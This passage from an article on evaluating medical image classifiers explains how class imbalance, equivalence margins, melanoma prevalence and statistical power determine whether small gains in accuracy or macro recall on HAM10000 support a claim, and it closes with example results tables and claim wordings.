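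### From accuracy to macro recall

The survey's probabilities concern accuracy, which 72% of the classification papers reported. Only 9% reported balanced accuracy (macro recall). The chance of a false claim is usually higher for macro recall than for accuracy when classes are strongly imbalanced, because a few images from rare classes determine much of the score.

The last section gave a case in which A and B disagree on 121 of the 2,003 images, spread over all seven classes. The standard error of the difference is then 0.55 points for accuracy and 1.83 points for macro recall. Dividing the lead by the standard error and looking up the result in a bell curve gives nearly the same answer as the Dirichlet calculation:

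| Lead | Chance of a false claim, accuracy | Chance of a false claim, macro recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3% | 29% |
| 2 points | below 0.1% | 14% |
| 3 points | below 0.1% | 5% |

A one-point lead is fairly good evidence in one column of a results table and very weak evidence in the next, even though both columns come from the same images.

At the median test size of the MICCAI papers, macro recall would be almost useless for judging a one-point difference on a collection like HAM10000. A stratified sample of 500 images would include six dermatofibromas, and classifying one more of them correctly would raise macro recall by 2.4 points.

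### The Claims Reloaded tool

The researchers have turned their formulas into a free online tool, DKFZ's *Claims Reloaded*. A reviewer who has only the published figures can type them in. A researcher can upload a file with one row per test image, giving the true class and each method's prediction (the format specified on DKFZ's *False claims estimator* page). The tool then produces a report with the estimated probability.

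Uploading the predictions is much better because it removes the need to assume how much the methods agree. According to DKFZ's *Data consent* page, the server processes the file in memory without storing it. The report includes a preview of the data and is deleted after 24 hours. Even so, the case numbers in the file should not identify patients.

For classification, the tool compares only accuracies, even when there are many classes. The uploaded file contains the data for a paired interval for macro recall, but the researcher must compute it separately. DKFZ's *How does it work?* says that people often call a claim robust if the probability is below 0.05, but the right threshold depends on the context. On an imbalanced test set, a "robust" result could come entirely from differences in how the methods classify moles.

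### Detectable is not the same as important

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) simulated two classifiers that differed by a trivial amount. With 50 data sets, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test found a statistically significant difference about 25% of the time. These findings were correct, but the difference was too small to be a reason to prefer either classifier.

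To tell an important difference from a merely detectable one, a researcher needs to know the smallest difference that matters, which is also the margin δ in an equivalence test. *Time for a change* (2016) treats classifiers as practically equivalent if their mean accuracies differ by less than one point. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026), which compares text classifiers, uses a margin of two points.

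That choice can change how a result is described. When B gains 50 images and loses 30, its one-point lead in accuracy is significant, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The methods are equivalent if the margin is two points, but the result is inconclusive if the margin is one point. An author who chose the margin after seeing the results could report either a significant improvement or an equally good method from the same 80 images.

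### Setting the smallest difference that matters

A margin copied from another paper says nothing about patients. Neither does the spread between seeds, which determines what an experiment can detect but not what is worth detecting. For a clinical claim, the researcher can start from the number of patients affected:

extra melanomas found per 1,000 lesions = 1,000 × prevalence × gain in melanoma recall

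The prevalence has to come from a setting like the one where the classifier would work. *A country-wide teledermatoscopy service in Estonia* describes a service in which dermatologists assess photographs of suspicious lesions from a distance. Its results imply 21 or 22 melanomas among 4,748 cases. In a British service that tested an AI system, *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* reports eight melanomas, and its other figures imply about 790 lesions. The table shows the effect of two more points of melanoma recall, assuming the gain carries over to each setting:

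| Setting | Melanomas per 1,000 lesions | Extra melanomas found per 1,000 | Lesions per extra melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian service | 4.5 | 0.09 | 11,000 |
| British service | 10 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| Example test set | 111 | 2.2 | 450 |

In Estonia, a two-point gain in recall would have meant finding less than half an extra melanoma over the 22 months of the study. The same gain looks 25 times as large on the example's test set. But rare benefits can still matter across a whole health system. If a country assessed a million lesions a year and 1% were melanomas, a two-point gain would mean finding 200 more melanomas a year.

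The gain in recall also has to outweigh any added false alarms. In the earlier illustration, a missed melanoma is as bad as 20 unnecessary biopsies. At 1% prevalence, two more points of recall catch 0.2 more melanomas per 1,000 lesions, which is as good as avoiding four unnecessary biopsies. A drop of 0.4 points in specificity would cancel that benefit by adding about four false alarms among the 990 other lesions. A paper that reports the gain in recall to one decimal place but rounds specificity to whole points can't show whether the new method is an improvement.

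In practice, one method can have higher recall and the other higher specificity. In the British study, the AI system found 91.0% of all skin cancers and the dermatologists found 97.0%, but specificity was 83.2% for the AI and 71.9% for the dermatologists. Among 1,000 such lesions, the AI would miss about five more cancers and raise about 100 fewer false alarms than the dermatologists. Whether that is better depends on what happens to the patients whose cancers are missed and on how many appointments the clinic has.

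The last step is to check that the experiment can detect the chosen difference. If two methods disagree on 10% of the melanomas, detecting a true two-point gain in melanoma recall with 80% power takes about 2,000 melanomas. HAM10000 has 1,113 melanoma images. With the 223 in the example's test set, the researcher could reliably detect only gains of about six points or more. Someone who learns this beforehand can collect more melanomas or choose a more modest claim.

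The researcher should write down the measure, the margin, the prevalence and the reason for the margin before scoring the test images. Developers of medical products already do something similar. *Response*, a reply to critics by the developers of a skin-lesion system called DERM, describes sensitivity targets they set in advance of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and two earlier-stage conditions. These are minimum levels, not differences between methods. With a 95% minimum, a rise from 94% to 96% changes whether a system is acceptable, but a rise from 96% to 98% does not.

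For a method that nobody plans to use in a clinic yet, the margin can depend on how much extra effort and computation the method requires. If it takes twice as long to train, a gain of half a point in macro recall may not justify the switch. A change to the training code that requires almost no extra work or computation could be worth adopting for a smaller gain.

### When small gains are worth having

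Researchers who defend one-point gains have three good arguments, and each needs its own evidence.

If ten successive methods each add half a point, the tenth is five points better than the starting point. But published gains can also arise by chance. Suppose ten new methods are no better than their predecessors, and each is published only because it happened to score higher in its test. If the standard error of each difference is 0.55 points, the average published gain is 0.44 points, and the ten gains seem to add up to 4.4 points. Showing that the progress is real requires comparing the latest method with the original one on new test images, with equal tuning for both. This is easier than confirming each step, because a five-point gain in accuracy would be about nine standard errors.

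Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that a model with a narrow lead can still be a reliable winner if it wins on most data sets. Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards, checking whether the model with the better average won on more than 60% of the data sets, whether its average lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the leads, and whether reversing the order required removing more than a fifth of the data sets. Depending on the leaderboard, between 39% and 75% of the pairs failed at least one check. Failures were no rarer with 57 subjects from a language benchmark than with seven, so adding similar data sets does not replace testing on different ones.

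Evidence of this kind is hard to gather for skin lesions. With a standard error of 1.83 points on each collection, a method with a true one-point gain in macro recall would win on a given collection only 71% of the time. Its chance of winning on six out of six, the fewest at which a sign test can reach significance, is 13%. Even if the gain were the same everywhere, detecting it with 80% power would take an average over about 26 collections like HAM10000. Five collections from different clinics could still show whether a new method fails on any of them.

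The third argument is that a method that uses fewer resources only has to be no worse. A network that runs on a phone could be valuable even if its accuracy is slightly lower. The author then needs to fix a margin in advance, measure the resources saved, and show that the lower end of the interval for the difference lies above minus the margin. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* uses a full equivalence test and, where there are several training seeds, resamples them in its paired comparisons.

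Suppose the network that needs less computation disagrees with A as often as B does, and its accuracy is 0.3 points lower than A's. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss in accuracy is 1.2 points, so the network is no less accurate than A within a margin of two points. For macro recall, the limit would be 3.0 points even if the two scores were identical. For melanoma recall, it would be 3.3 points if the network found ten melanomas that A missed and missed ten that A found. With the same two-point margin, a table with equal scores in every column could therefore support "no less accurate" but not "no worse at finding melanomas", which is what a clinic would want to know.

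### Writing up the result

A results row for method A could look like this, with macro recall as the headline measure and the class with the highest softmax value as the prediction:

| Method | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro precision | Macro specificity | Macro recall, five seeds | Macro recall, five splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.6% ± 1.5 | 76.2% ± 4.0 | 77.7% ± 3.7 | 96.6% ± 0.4 | mean 76.2%, SD 1.0 | mean 76.2% ± 4.1 |

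The first four scores come from one network tested on 2,003 images, and each ± is a 95% interval that reflects the choice of test images. The five seeds share one split, and SD is the standard deviation over runs. The last ± is a 95% interval corrected for the overlap between splits. The seeds and the splits share their first run, so the row represents nine training runs. All the values are invented. The first four intervals treat the images as independent, but with real data the researcher would resample lesions or patients.

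The counts for each class belong directly below:

| | nv | mel | bkl | bcc | akiec | vasc | df |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1,261/1,341 | 145/223 | 165/220 | 82/103 | 42/65 | 24/28 | 16/23 |
| Precision | 1,261/1,357 | 145/214 | 165/219 | 82/103 | 42/60 | 24/27 | 16/23 |
| Specificity | 566/662 | 1,711/1,780 | 1,729/1,783 | 1,879/1,900 | 1,920/1,938 | 1,972/1,975 | 1,973/1,980 |

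Readers can compute any interval for a single class from the fractions. To compare with B, they also need the same rows for B and the number of images gained and lost in each class.

The wording of a claim should match the evidence. Oh reports that at major AI conferences, often more than 30% of papers call their results "state-of-the-art" in the abstract, and suggests phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" when gains are narrow or inconsistent. Three sentences about A and B show how stronger claims require more evidence.

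"On the same 2,003 images from HAM10000, the network trained with method B had a macro recall of 79.1%, compared with 76.2% for method A (95% interval for the difference: −0.7 to 6.5 points)." One run of each method is enough to support this sentence, provided the split keeps each lesion's images together and nobody used the test images for tuning. It reports a result without claiming that B is better. Of the three sentences, it is the strongest that the constructed example supports.

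"On HAM10000, method B trains networks with higher macro recall than method A, by 3 points on average over ten splits (95% interval: 1 to 5 points)." This is a claim about training methods, so both methods need the same splits, new seeds for each split and equal tuning. After correction for overlapping splits, an interval this narrow requires the paired differences to have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The claim applies only to patients from the same sources as the dataset. If the smallest difference that matters is 2 points, the interval does not show that the gain is large enough, because it includes gains as small as 1 point.

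Suppose a paper claims that "in services where 1% of lesions are melanomas, replacing network A with network B would find at least one more melanoma per 2,000 lesions, without more false alarms." At this prevalence, one more melanoma per 2,000 lesions is a gain of five points in melanoma recall, so the whole interval for the gain has to lie above five points. The interval for the change in the false-alarm rate has to rule out a meaningful rise. The images must come from such services, and the researchers must fix the thresholds beforehand. They don't need more training runs, because the claim is about two finished networks. But if the true gain is nine points and the networks disagree on 15% of melanomas, they need about 700 melanomas for an 80% chance that the recall interval lies above five points. A service with this prevalence would have to assess 70,000 lesions to find that many, so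 the researchers would probably collect melanomas from several clinics and measure specificity on a separate series of consecutive patients.
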